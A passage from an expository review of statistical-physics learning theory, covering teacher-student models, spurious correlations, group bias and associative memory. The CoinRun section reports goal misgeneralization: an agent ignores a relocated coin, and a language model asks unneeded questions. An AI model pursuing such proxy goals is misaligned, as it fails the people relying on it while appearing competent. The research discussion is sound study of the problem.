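where $\mu_\ell$ is the average of $f(z)$ times the Hermite polynomial of degree $\ell$. At the start $R$ is only about $1/\sqrt N$, so the lowest power with a nonzero coefficient dominates. Gérard Ben Arous and others call its degree, not counting $\ell=0$, the information exponent $k$. The overlap then grows at a rate proportional to $\eta R^{k-1}$.

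For $k=1$, the push toward the teacher is present from the start, and on the order of $N$ examples are enough. For $k=2$, the overlap grows exponentially from its small initial value, which takes about $N\log N$ examples. For larger $k$, the push is so weak at first that noise can outweigh it. Each step adds a random component to the weights, which dilutes the overlap at a rate proportional to $\eta^2R$. The push is stronger than this dilution only if $\eta$ is below about $R^{k-2}$, or $N^{-(k-2)/2}$ at the start. With such a small learning rate, the student needs on the order of $N^{k-1}$ examples.

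A single ReLU is an easy target because it has a linear part, so $k=1$. The function $z^3-3z$ is hard, with $k=3$. For $N=1{,}000$, the ReLU takes on the order of a thousand examples to learn, and $z^3-3z$ takes on the order of a million. The function $z^3$ is easy despite having the same degree, because it equals $(z^3-3z)+3z$ and the student can learn the right direction from the term $3z$.

In a multi-index target, learning one direction can make the next easier to learn. If $y=z_1+z_1z_2$, the student first learns $z_1$ from the linear term. Once it has learned $z_1$, the product is linear in $z_2$, so the second direction becomes easy too. The target $z_1z_2z_3$ has no lower-degree term to learn first. Emmanuel Abbe and others measure the difficulty of these targets by the leap exponent, the largest jump in degree that the student has to make. The leap and information exponents also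 depend on the inputs. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that correlations between latent variables can lower the effective information exponent.

### One large step, and reusing data

Ba and others studied what a network gains from one very large gradient step on its first layer. If the student's output is near zero at the start, this step roughly applies Hebb's rule to each hidden unit and moves the weights toward the linear part of the target. After this step and a refit of the last layer, the network can predict nonlinear targets better than random-feature and kernel methods. Dandi, Cui and others extended the analysis to several steps and found that the network learns further directions one after another if the target has a staircase structure.

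Dandi, Troiani, Krzakala, Zdeborová and others, and Arnaboldi and others, showed that the information and leap exponents do not set the limits for gradient descent when the student sees the same examples again. Researchers had at first expected those limits to hold in general. According to Zhou and colleagues, a two-layer network that sees examples repeatedly can learn directions with an information exponent above two.

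After a step on an example with label $y$, the student's weighted sum for that example shifts by about $\eta y\,\phi'(\lambda)$. When the example is used again, the gradient is proportional to $y\,\phi'(\lambda+\eta y\,\phi'(\lambda))$, which contains a term in $y^2$. For $y=z^3-3z$, $y^2$ contains $18(z^2-1)$ and so has an information exponent of two. The student then needs about $N\log N$ examples instead of $N^2$. Reusing examples this way does not help with some targets, such as the sign of $z_1z_2z_3$, whose square is always 1.

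Saad and Solla's equations do not hold when training reuses examples, because the weights already depend on the examples seen before. Dynamical mean-field theory handles this case by tracking correlations between the network's states at different training times, as well as overlaps at a single time. Its equations become harder to solve as training continues, because the number of quantities to track grows with the number of steps.

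In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) use the replica method to study the solutions that training on a fixed data set reaches. Their networks have many hidden units but far more inputs, and are trained to minimize a loss with a penalty on large weights (weight decay). They find three kinds of solution. In the symmetric solution, the student's units are interchangeable. In the specialized solution, the student's units align with the teacher's. In the third, which they call memorization, the student's units settle into definite weights that don't align with the teacher's, and the student generalizes poorly.

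Nwemadji and colleagues tested the theory in networks with 500 inputs and 10 hidden units, using both plain gradient descent and Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. The measured errors agreed well with those of the predicted solutions, but training did not always find the best solution. Without label noise, the best possible student makes no errors once there is at least one example per weight. Gradient descent specialized only at about 2.3 examples per weight with ReLUs and 2.5 with sigmoidal units, later than the theory predicted for the loss it was minimizing. They suggest that gradient descent may be attracted to atypical solutions, which their theory does not count. With noisy labels, too much weight decay also delays specialization, and in the limit prevents it.

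### Networks as wide as the input

A network with few hidden units can represent only functions of a few directions. If the width is proportional to $N$, the number of weights grows as $N^2$, and so does the number of examples that the student needs to recover them. The number of overlaps also grows as $N^2$, so the usual reduction to a few order parameters fails.

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved the case in which each hidden unit squares its weighted sum. Without noise, the label is then

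$$y=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\left(\frac{\mathbf w^*_k\cdot\mathbf x}{\sqrt N}\right)^2=\frac{\mathbf x^{\top}\mathbf S\,\mathbf x}{N},\qquad \mathbf S=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbf w^*_k\mathbf w_k^{*\top}.$$

The student only has to find the matrix $\mathbf S$, and each label is a linear measurement of it. For a width of $K=\kappa N$ with $\kappa\le1$, the best student makes no errors once the number of examples exceeds $(\kappa-\kappa^2/2)N^2$. For wider networks, the threshold is $N^2/2$. A network with 1,000 inputs and 500 hidden units has 500,000 weights, but 375,000 examples are enough. Rotating the hidden units into one another doesn't change $\mathbf S$, so the threshold equals the number of remaining degrees of freedom.

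For the same reason, no student can recover the teacher's individual hidden units. Maillard and colleagues also built an algorithm that alternates AMP with a method for removing noise from matrices and reaches the best possible error at every sample ratio. They were surprised to find that, on noiseless data, a single run of gradient descent ended with twice the Bayes-optimal error, while the average prediction of many runs from different starting points came very close to the optimum. Gibbs learning, which draws solutions at random, would behave in exactly this way, but nobody has proved that gradient descent draws its solutions at random too.

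### General activations and several layers

In a 2025 paper, published in *Physical Review X* in 2026, Barbier and colleagues analyze more general networks, which have one or more hidden layers of width proportional to that of the input. The number of examples is on the order of $N^2$. They say that analyzing such networks in this regime had been an open problem for decades. The student is again Bayes-optimal.

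For networks with one hidden layer, the theory predicts two phases. With few examples, the student learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher, and the higher-order terms act as noise. Its error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or binary. The student has learned a substitute for the teacher's rule that works on Gaussian inputs but may not work on others. Above a threshold number of examples, the student's hidden units specialize and the higher-order terms become useful. Units with a large weight in the output layer specialize first.

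In networks with two hidden layers, the layer nearest the input learns first. In one case, where both hidden layers were half as wide as the input, the second layer began to specialize at about $2.8N^2$ examples, or nearly four per weight. Learning from a deeper teacher takes more data per layer.

The main assumption behind the result is that, on a new input, the outputs of the teacher and of students drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian. For two hidden layers, the activation function must have no quadratic Hermite term, which allows tanh but not ReLUs. For three or more, it must also have no linear term, which rules out all the standard activation functions. Barbier and colleagues say they do this to keep the number of order parameters manageable, not because the method fails.

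They also do not claim that all their formulas are exact. They expect exactness for one hidden layer without a quadratic term, and for deep networks without linear and quadratic terms. Specialization is impossible for purely quadratic units, but the equations seem to predict it at some widths. The free entropy is then off by at most about 1%, and they can't tell whether the error comes from the theory or the numerical solution.

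Simulations agreed closely with the predicted errors and overlaps. Most used 150 to 200 inputs, but some runs with three hidden layers used only 30, because the sampling algorithm got stuck in larger networks. These simulations started close to the teacher, so they confirm that the specialized solution exists and has the predicted error, but they don't show that training would find it.

From a random start, however, both the sampling algorithm and Adam, a widely used optimizer, quickly reached a plateau. In one-layer networks whose output weights were all equal, the time to escape it grew exponentially with $N$. The error on the plateau equaled that of the unspecialized solution, or twice that for Adam with ReLUs. For Gaussian output weights, the tests did not settle whether specialization is hard. Depth helped the sampling algorithm somewhat. In two-layer networks it got as far as specializing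 the first layer, while Adam did not.

Zhou and colleagues returned to Saad and Solla's setting, where each training step uses a fresh example, but made the network as wide as the input. They tracked the distribution of the overlaps instead of each overlap separately. Early in training, this distribution is Gaussian, and two kinds of average describe the whole process. The student learns the teacher's linear part after on the order of $N$ examples and its quadratic part after on the order of $N^2$. Then a few overlaps grow much larger than the rest, and the Gaussian description breaks down.

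How long specialization takes depends on the degree $r$ of the activation function's lowest Hermite term above degree two, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, up to logarithmic factors, specialization needs on the order of $N^{1+r/2}$ examples at a fixed learning rate, or $N^r$ if the learning rate has to shrink to control the noise. The fixed-rate estimate held in simulations with up to 560 inputs and as many hidden units. They attribute this to the damping of the noise by the quadratic part that the student has already learned.

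This makes the hardness in the 2025 paper easier to interpret. With a fixed set of order $N^2$ examples, the best student could specialize, but the algorithms tested there may take exponentially long to do so. Gradient descent takes only polynomial time when it has a steady supply of new examples, but it uses many more than the best student needs.

A ReLU student unit can also specialize in the direction opposite to a teacher unit, because a ReLU outputs $z/2+|z|/2$ and the second term is the same for $z$ and $-z$. If the output weights are fixed, the student then remains stuck with an imperfect solution. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir had shown earlier that a few extra hidden units can help.

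### Real data, unknown teachers and deep training

Barbier and colleagues give intellectual curiosity and "major practical and economic importance" as reasons to understand how networks generalize. They also point out that the number of parameters in large language models grows in proportion to the number of training tokens, as in their own setting, and hope that some of their insights apply to these models.

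So far, this work has made only partial use of real data. Barbier and colleagues trained on MNIST images reduced to 12 by 12 pixels, and the errors matched a theory that describes the images only by the correlations between their pixels, except when examples were few. But the labels came from a random network, so the student was not learning to recognize digits. Zhou and colleagues list the hidden manifold model, which ties labels to the structure of the inputs, among the models to try next in wide networks.

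The teachers are also unrealistically convenient. In most of these results for wide networks, the student has the teacher's architecture, and in Nwemadji and colleagues' study it even starts with the correct output weights. Barbier and colleagues say their approach extends to a student with wrong assumptions, but the Nishimori condition would no longer simplify the calculation. Real tasks have no teacher network to compare with, and Zhou and colleagues say that recognizing the stages of learning from the trained network alone is an open challenge.

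The theories of depth and of training are still separate. The multi-layer result describes what a student can learn from its data, and Barbier and colleagues explicitly make no theoretical claim about how learning proceeds. Zhou and colleagues describe training, but only for two-layer networks with fixed output weights. They argue that training on each example once is close to current practice for large language models, which use most of their data only once or twice. But those models also have many layers, and neither theory covers their attention layers.

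## 2020 to 2026: biased data, spurious correlations and distribution shift

In almost all the calculations so far, new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so a student can safely use any feature that correlates with the label. A classifier trained mostly on images of boats on blue water may partly rely on the blue, and this mistake shows only when a boat appears against a different background. Researchers call such a link between a feature and the label a spurious correlation.

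### Why a student relies on the wrong feature

Suppose each input has two Gaussian features, $u$ and $s$, with mean zero and variance one, and the label is simply $u$. In the training data, the two features have a correlation of $c=0.9$. The student predicts $au+bs$ and has unlimited data. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize

$$\mathbb E\,(u-au-bs)^2+\lambda\,(a^2+b^2).$$

Without a penalty ($\lambda=0$), the student learns $a=1$ and $b=0$. With $\lambda=0.5$, it learns $a=0.48$ and $b=0.31$. The penalty applies to the squares of the weights, so it is smaller for two medium weights than for one large one, and the student can split the weight because $s$ is a good substitute for $u$. With this penalty, the student's squared error is 0.08 on the training distribution, but 0.66 if the correlation flips to −0.9.

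The weight on the spurious feature is

$$b=\frac{c\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-c^2}.$$

It rises from zero to a maximum at $\lambda=\sqrt{1-c^2}\approx0.44$ and then falls, because a very strong penalty shrinks both weights.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), who work at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), outside the French, Swiss and Italian groups, proved a version of this for inputs with many components in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their model, half of the components form a core feature that determines the label, and the other half form a spurious feature. To measure how much a model relies on the spurious feature, they replace the core feature with an unrelated one, for example by putting a truck in front of the boat's blue background. They calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label, "boat". This covariance is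 zero for a model that ignores the background. In the two-feature example, the covariance is $bc=0.28$.

With more examples than weights and no penalty, the covariance is zero on average, because the fitted weights equal the true ones plus an error that depends on the label noise, which is independent of the spurious feature. With a penalty, the covariance follows a matrix version of the formula above, in which a larger effective penalty replaces $\lambda$ to account for the limited data.

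With enough examples, the penalty that minimizes the ordinary test error lies in the range where a stronger penalty still increases reliance on the spurious feature. For example, if each core component has a spurious partner with a correlation of 0.9, and there are two examples per weight and label noise of variance 0.25, Bombari and Mondelli's formulas give a best penalty of about 0.12. Compared with no penalty, it lowers the test error from 0.50 to 0.37 and raises the covariance from 0 to 0.25.

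Even with a covariance of zero, the unpenalized student is vulnerable to distribution shift. Its weights are noisy, and if all the correlations flip in this example, its error is about 2.6, compared with 0.9 for the student with the best penalty.

A model gives more weight to a spurious feature if it is strongly correlated with the core feature, and also if it is simple, meaning that most of its variation lies in a few directions. Bombari and Mondelli tested the effect of simplicity on photographs of boats and trucks by spreading the variation of the background more evenly over all directions. The models then relied less on the background, but their ordinary test error rose, because a blue background still helps identify boats when the boats in the test set also tend to have one.

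Very large models can rely on spurious features even without a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a random-feature model with many more features than examples makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs. If the model itself has no penalty, the equivalent regression has one of strength

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2},$$

where $\mu_1^2$ is the strength of the activation function's linear part and $\tilde\mu^2$ that of the rest. In simulations, a model with tanh units relied on the spurious feature and one with almost linear units hardly did. A trained two-layer network also did so on colored digits and on the boats and trucks, with little or no penalty.

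### Two groups with two labeling rules

A model can also fail because its data come from several groups of people. *Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drug trials that included too few women, who then suffered more side effects. The team, which includes Saglietti at Bocconi, built a solvable version of this problem called the Teacher-Mixture model.

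The two groups of inputs are Gaussian clouds centered at $\mathbf v/\sqrt N$ and $-\mathbf v/\sqrt N$, each with its own variance and teacher. A single linear classifier learns from both groups by minimizing a convex loss. The replica method reduces the problem to a few overlaps, including those of the classifier with each teacher and with the shift $\mathbf v$, which determine the accuracy for each group. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues divide one group's accuracy by the other's and treat a ratio below 80% as a strong bias.

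The classifier favors the larger group when the two groups follow different rules. It can also be strongly biased when both groups follow the same rule, even though a perfect classifier then exists. This happens if group membership correlates with the label and one group is small, and it gets worse when data are scarce. Equal group sizes do not guarantee equal accuracy, because the number of examples a group needs depends on its variance. In some cases, a group that supplies only 10% of the data gets the higher accuracy because its inputs vary little.

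Sarao Mannelli and colleagues tested three remedies:

- Training a separate classifier for each group tends to hurt the smaller group. If the rules are similar enough, what the classifier learns from one group also helps with the other. With a moderate amount of data, even the larger group benefits.
- Giving some examples more weight in the loss can equalize the groups by one definition of fairness, but different definitions require different weights. In the one case where several nearly agreed, accuracy dropped sharply for both groups.
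- Training two coupled classifiers, one per group, with a penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\mathbf w_+-\mathbf w_-\rVert^2$ that pulls their weights together, worked best. Nearly the same $\gamma$ came closest to satisfying all the definitions, without lowering the larger group's accuracy.

Preliminary tests of the coupled classifiers on photographs of celebrities were promising. The method requires each person's group membership, either known in advance or estimated by clustering, and the team warns that more complicated correlations in real data may make it less effective.

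### The favored group changes during training

These results describe the classifier at the end of training. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) studied the same model during training, with a linear student that sees each example once. They explicitly solved the equations for the overlaps and proved that the solution becomes exact in high dimension.

They first considered two groups of equal size and variance that follow the same rule. The shift between the groups is slightly aligned with the teacher, so group membership predicts the label fairly well and acts as a spurious feature. The student learns the shift and the teacher on different timescales,

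$$\tau_{\text{shift}}=\frac{1}{\eta\,(v+\bar\Delta)},\qquad \tau_{\text{teacher}}=\frac{1}{\eta\,\bar\Delta},$$

where $\eta$ sets the learning rate, $\bar\Delta$ is the average variance of the groups, and $v=\lVert\mathbf v\rVert^2/N$. Time is the number of examples per input dimension. Gradient descent learns faster in directions where the inputs vary more, and they vary most along the shift.

In one of their examples, $v=16$, $\bar\Delta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$. The student aligns with the spurious feature after about 0.12 examples per input dimension, when it already predicts up to 90% of the labels correctly. It turns toward the teacher only after about 20 examples per dimension, more than 150 times as many. Stopping training in between would give a fairly accurate classifier that relies on the spurious feature.

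With two slightly different rules, the favored group can change twice. At first the student does better on a group in which most labels are the same, then on the group with the larger variance. To see which group wins in the end, take $v=0$ and a small learning rate. The student's weights then approach a multiple of

$$\rho\sqrt{\Delta_+}\,\mathbf w_+^*+(1-\rho)\sqrt{\Delta_-}\,\mathbf w_-^*,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of examples from the first group and $\Delta_\pm$ are the variances. In a run with two changes, a majority group with 75% of the examples and variance 0.1 is ahead at first. The minority group, with variance 0.5, overtakes it, but the majority wins in the end because $0.75\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.24$ exceeds $0.25\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.18$.

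Jain and colleagues reproduced both changes with a two-layer ReLU network trained to detect rotated digits, with image brightness corresponding to the variance. On CIFAR-10, changing the relative size of the groups made almost no difference until late in training. This matters for methods that use a model's early mistakes to find the disadvantaged examples, because the group that is behind early in training may not be behind at the end.

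### Transfer and adversarial training

In transfer learning, a student starts from what it learned on a related task. One case can be solved exactly with the least-squares formula of Hastie and colleagues for fewer examples than weights. When gradient descent starts from zero, the first term of the error is $r^2(1-\alpha)$, where $r$ is the length of the teacher's weight vector. If gradient descent starts instead from the weights of another teacher of the same length, the student only has to learn the difference between the two teachers. The factor $r^2$ then becomes $2r^2(1-\cos\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two weight vectors.

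Transfer therefore helps if $\cos\varphi$ is above 1/2 and hurts if it is below. With $r^2=1$, label noise of variance 0.25 and half as many examples as weights, a source teacher with $\cos\varphi=0.9$ lowers the error from 0.75 to 0.35, while an unrelated source raises it to 1.25. With more examples than weights, gradient descent reaches the same solution from any starting point, so transfer makes no difference.

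Adversarial training prepares a student for an attacker who may move each input by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. For a linear student, the best attack adds $\epsilon\lVert\mathbf w\rVert$ to the size of every error, so training minimizes

$$\mathbb E\,\bigl(|y-\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x|+\epsilon\lVert\mathbf w\rVert\bigr)^2 .$$

This again penalizes large weights, which can make a student rely on a spurious feature. In the two-feature example, a student trained against small attacks still uses only $u$, but above $\epsilon\approx0.35$ it begins to use $s$. At $\epsilon=0.5$, its weights are about 0.77 on $u$ and 0.20 on $s$. This lowers its error under attack from 0.25 to 0.23, but makes it more vulnerable if the correlation flips.

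### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before.

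Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether the color or the shape was the goal.

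### What the solvable models share with CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues themselves make the comparison with supervised learning, where a model can also use a feature that predicts success in training but not elsewhere. They expect agents to learn such proxies when these are simpler than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback. Bombari and Mondelli's result on simple features and the short timescale in *Bias in Motion* are exact versions of the idea that simplicity favors a proxy.

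The two-feature example can also produce an effect like that of the 2% of levels. If $s$ always equals $u$ in training, a student with a small penalty puts about half of its weight on each feature. With a penalty of 0.01, drawing $s$ independently in 2% of the examples lowers the weight on $s$ from 0.50 to 0.16.

However, the proxy in CoinRun, running to the right, fits the training data perfectly, so no amount of data from the same levels would distinguish it from reaching the coin. In the regression models, this happens only when the two features are identical. Whenever the correlation between $s$ and $u$ is below 1, $s$ predicts the label less well than $u$, so with enough data and no penalty the student finds the true rule.

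The bigger difference is that these students, like the perceptron, have no skill that could stay intact while the goal changes. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by whether an agent's path in the new environment looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like an unoptimized policy, and a linear student has no path to test. Langosco and colleagues also say that it is difficult to separate a failure of capability from a failure of goal in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward.

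The failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a language model had to evaluate expressions such as $x+y-3$ and ask the user for the unknown values. All the examples in its prompt had two unknowns. When an expression had none, the model still gave the right answer, but first asked unnecessary questions such as "What's 6?", as if it had to ask at least one.

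By their definition, a model is capable of a task if it can learn it quickly with a little further training, compared with learning it from scratch. The two-feature student is too simple to show this in an interesting way, because it has only two weights to learn in either case. A solvable model with a two-layer student might show it. If the student's hidden units had found both $u$ and $s$ after long training, but its last layer used only $s$, a few new examples could correct the last layer. The theory of feature learning already describes how hidden units find such directions.

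### Rewards, preferences and weak supervisors

In *The RL Perceptron*, a student learns a policy by making a series of decisions in each episode and receiving rewards. But the same teacher, which represents the perfect policy, determines both which decisions are correct and what earns a reward, so the model contains no second goal that fits the training data equally well.

Perceptron theory already covers a simple form of preference learning. Suppose a person compares two random Gaussian inputs and prefers the one for which the teacher's weighted sum is higher. Their choice is given by the sign of the teacher's sum for the difference between the inputs, which is also Gaussian. Learning from comparisons is therefore the same problem as learning from labels, with the same error curves. Those curves do not cover the next step in training a language model, searching for outputs that score highly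 under the learned preferences, because the search changes the distribution of the outputs.

A student can also be trained on labels from a model weaker than itself. If it ends up better than this teacher, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization. For example, suppose the weak teacher's weights equal the true ones, of squared length 1, plus random noise of squared length 0.5. A student that copies the teacher has an error of 0.5. A student trained by ridge regression on unlimited labels from the teacher shrinks these weights, and with the best penalty its error is 0.33.

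*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) calculates the exact high-dimensional error when both models use ridge regression and identifies when the student outperforms the teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study random-feature models in which the stronger model is wider. For ReLU units and one type of target, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. This result assumes Gaussian universality and depends on when the student stops training. Oliveira and Paquette work in Montreal, so researchers outside Europe are also using methods close to those of the European groups to study questions related to AI oversight.

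### Does alignment reduce to generalization?

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose treating alignment as a generalization problem. They consider a large collection of requirements instead of one training objective, each requirement with its own loss, data distribution and acceptable error. They ask whether a learner given some of the requirements also satisfies the others.

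They can test a finished model rigorously. For example, a tester can draw 600 new requirements at random and check each on 35 examples. A model that violates more than 1% of all requirements by a margin above 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) has at most a 5% chance of passing every check. This guarantee holds regardless of how the model works.

CoinRun supports part of their claim. The agent failed to generalize, and a test that included levels with the coin elsewhere would have revealed this. But every guarantee in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's paper holds only for the chosen distribution of requirements. If the coin is at the right end in all of them, the agent passes. To include requirements with the coin elsewhere, someone must already suspect that its position matters. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list the choice of requirements among their open problems. Failures on rare but dangerous requirements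 can also have little effect on the average, as failures on rare inputs do in a learning curve.

The framework also does not distinguish an incompetent model from a competent one with the wrong goal, because both violate requirements. Langosco and colleagues consider the competent model with the wrong goal more dangerous.

Their training method assumes that a single model can satisfy all requirements with some margin. The Teacher-Mixture model shows how this assumption can fail. If the two groups follow different rules and the accuracy required on each is high enough, no single linear classifier meets both requirements, however one weights the examples. The coupled classifiers avoid this problem by using different classifier weights for each group.

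Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a learner must see before it satisfies unseen ones. A typical-case calculation could answer this for a simple family of teachers, each representing one requirement. The calculation would assume a distribution of requirements, so it could not show whether those requirements capture what people want.

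## 2016 to 2026: associative memory returns and meets diffusion models

The students in the solvable models described so far output a label or a number. A generative model outputs an image or text, and it can fail by reproducing one of its training examples. Physicists already had a theory of systems that reproduce examples, because Hopfield's 1982 network does so by design. From 2016 on, researchers raised the capacity of such networks far above the limit of about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Some physicists then used the same mathematics to explain how image generators memorize.

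### Steeper energy functions

Under Hebb's rule, each stored pattern $\boldsymbol\xi^\mu$ lowers the energy of a state $\mathbf s$ in proportion to the square of $\boldsymbol\xi^\mu\cdot\mathbf s$. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, argue that this energy falls too slowly as the state approaches a pattern. Several patterns then contribute about equally, and the network confuses them. They replaced the square with a steeper function $F$:

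$$E(\mathbf s)=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}F(\boldsymbol\xi^\mu\cdot\mathbf s).$$

Take $F(x)=x^n$ and start the network in the first pattern. Flipping one neuron lowers the overlap with this pattern from $N$ to $N-2$, which raises the energy by $N^n-(N-2)^n\approx2nN^{n-1}$. The other patterns have random overlaps of about $\sqrt N$. Their contributions have random signs and add up to about $2n\sqrt{(2n-3)!!\,P\,N^{n-1}}$, where $(2n-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. The signal from the first pattern exceeds this noise as long as $P$ grows no faster than $N^{n-1}$. If no neuron may be wrong, the limit is

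$$P\approx\frac{N^{n-1}}{2\,(2n-3)!!\,\ln N}.$$

With 10,000 neurons, the limit rises from about 540 patterns for Hopfield's original energy ($n=2$) to about 1.8 million for $n=3$. But the $n=3$ energy has a connection for every group of three neurons, about $N^3/6$ in all, compared with $N^2/2$ for pairs. Both networks store about 0.11 bits per connection.

Earlier models had the same growth in capacity. Krotov and Hopfield cite several, and Gabrié and colleagues trace the scaling to a 1987 paper by Gardner. Krotov and Hopfield added a link to deep learning. One update of their memory is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer, and $n=2$ corresponds to ReLUs. They trained 2,000 memories on MNIST digits and got slightly fewer test errors with $n=3$ than with $n=2$. For small $n$, each learned memory records a feature that several digits share, so it doesn't look like a digit. For large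 $n$, a single memory has to contain all the information about a digit, so it becomes a blurred prototype.

Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, went to the limit of this series with $F(x)=e^x$. They proved that $N$ neurons can then store $e^{\alpha N}$ random patterns for any $\alpha$ below $\frac12\log2$, which is nearly $2^{N/2}$ patterns. If a random fraction $\rho$ of the neurons starts in the wrong state, updating each neuron once still restores every pattern, with probability close to one, as long as

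$$\alpha<\tfrac12 I(1-2\rho),\qquad I(x)=\tfrac12\left[(1+x)\log(1+x)+(1-x)\log(1-x)\right].$$

The damaged copy has an overlap of $(1-2\rho)N$ with its original. An unrelated pattern matches the copy equally well with probability about $e^{-NI(1-2\rho)}$. There are about $e^{2\alpha N}$ pairs of patterns, so these accidental matches are absent when $2\alpha$ is below $I(1-2\rho)$. For 100 neurons, the formula gives about $10^{15}$ patterns without damage, 100 million with 10% of the neurons wrong, and about 60 with 30% wrong.

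### Retrieval and attention

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, turn a text into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Their attention layers repeatedly replace each vector with a result computed from a weighted average over the list. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, found the same operation in an associative memory. They extended the exponential energy to states and patterns with continuous components, and their retrieval step replaces the state $\mathbf x$ by

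$$\mathbf x_{\text{new}}=\sum_\mu a_\mu\boldsymbol\xi^\mu,\qquad a_\mu=\frac{e^{\beta\,\boldsymbol\xi^\mu\cdot\mathbf x}}{\sum_\nu e^{\beta\,\boldsymbol\xi^\nu\cdot\mathbf x}} .$$

The step computes the state's overlap with every pattern, turns the overlaps into positive weights that add up to one, and averages the patterns with these weights. If the overlaps are 5 and 3 and $\beta=1$, the two patterns get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. At $\beta=5$, the closer pattern gets almost all the weight, so a single step retrieves it.

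Attention computes the following for a query vector $\mathbf q$, with keys $\mathbf k_j$ of dimension $D$ and values $\mathbf v_j$:

$$\mathbf z=\sum_j a_j\mathbf v_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf k_j/\sqrt D}}{\sum_l e^{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf k_l/\sqrt D}} .$$

| Associative memory | Attention |
|---|---|
| State $\mathbf x$ | Query $\mathbf q$ |
| Patterns $\boldsymbol\xi^\mu$ in the comparison | Keys $\mathbf k_j$ |
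| Steepness $\beta$ | $1/\sqrt D$ |
| Weights $a_\mu$ | Attention weights $a_j$ |
| Patterns $\boldsymbol\xi^\mu$ in the average | Values $\mathbf v_j$ |

Only the last row needs an adjustment. The memory uses the same patterns for comparison and averaging, whereas a transformer computes its keys and values with separate learned matrices. Ramsauer and colleagues account for this difference by multiplying the retrieved result by another matrix.

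This identity between two formulas holds regardless of what a transformer has learned, so it does not establish that trained attention layers retrieve single patterns. The step retrieves a pattern only if it is well separated from the others, and otherwise returns an average. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention mostly averages over all the patterns in the first layers of transformers, and over some of them in higher layers. The exponential capacity also does not measure how many facts a language model remembers from training, because the "stored" patterns are vectors computed from the current text.

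### Capacity from the random energy model

In *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023), Lucibello and Mézard calculated how many patterns this continuous memory can hold. Suppose it stores $P=e^{\alpha N}$ patterns whose components are independent standard Gaussians, and the state is at the first pattern. This pattern contributes about $e^{\beta N}$ to the sum in the denominator of $a_\mu$, and the other patterns together contribute noise.

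The noise is the partition function of the random energy model, a simple spin glass in which every configuration has an independent random energy. Its solution has two cases:

$$\frac1N\log\sum_{\mu\ge2}e^{\beta\,\boldsymbol\xi^\mu\cdot\mathbf x}\;\to\;\begin{cases}\alpha+\beta^2/2&\text{for }\beta<\sqrt{2\alpha},\\ \beta\sqrt{2\alpha}&\text{for }\beta\ge\sqrt{2\alpha}.\end{cases}$$

In the upper case, exponentially many patterns contribute to the noise. In the lower case, the few patterns with the largest overlaps dominate, and the random energy model is in its glass phase. The memory retrieves the first pattern if $\beta$ exceeds the noise exponent. The threshold is therefore $\alpha=\beta-\beta^2/2$ for $\beta$ below 1, and $\alpha=1/2$ for larger $\beta$. Signal and noise both grow exponentially with $N$, so the smaller one is negligible at large $N$, and the calculation is much shorter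 than for Hopfield's model.

This threshold is exact for a typical pattern. Retrieving every pattern is harder because some of the exponentially many patterns are too short to stand out from the noise. Lucibello and Mézard give a lower bound on the capacity for retrieving every pattern, which reaches $\alpha=\frac14\log2\approx0.17$ at large $\beta$. If all patterns have the same length, the two thresholds coincide. The capacity then rises without limit as $\beta$ grows, but the state must start ever closer to a pattern to retrieve it. Because the number of patterns grows exponentially with $N$, simulations were possible only for small $N$. Their extrapolation agreed reasonably well with the theory.

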